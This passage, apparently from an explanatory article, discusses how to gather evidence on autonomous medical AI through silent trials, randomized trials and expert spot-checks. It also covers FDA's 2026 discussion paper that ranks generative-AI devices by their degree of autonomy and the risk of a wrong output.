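To collect better evidence, Price wants FDA to require developers to test their systems with minimal clinician involvement, and he wants experts to check random samples of the output once a system is in use. A hospital could start with a silent trial that compares the AI's decisions with those of clinicians who use it and clinicians who don't. Because the AI wouldn't act on its decisions, the trial would miss errors that appear only when it does. To find those errors, researchers would have to randomize patients to the AI alone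 or to the AI with clinician review, with a way to stop treatment quickly if something went wrong.

Regulators have begun to consider how to treat AI that acts on its own. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models, and asked for comments by 19 October. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes a scale that runs from giving information to acting without supervision. A separate scale rates the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection without supervision would rank below ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, where an error can be fatal and there is little time to correct it. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled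 Medical Devices* says that the discussion paper is not draft guidance and proposes no change in policy.
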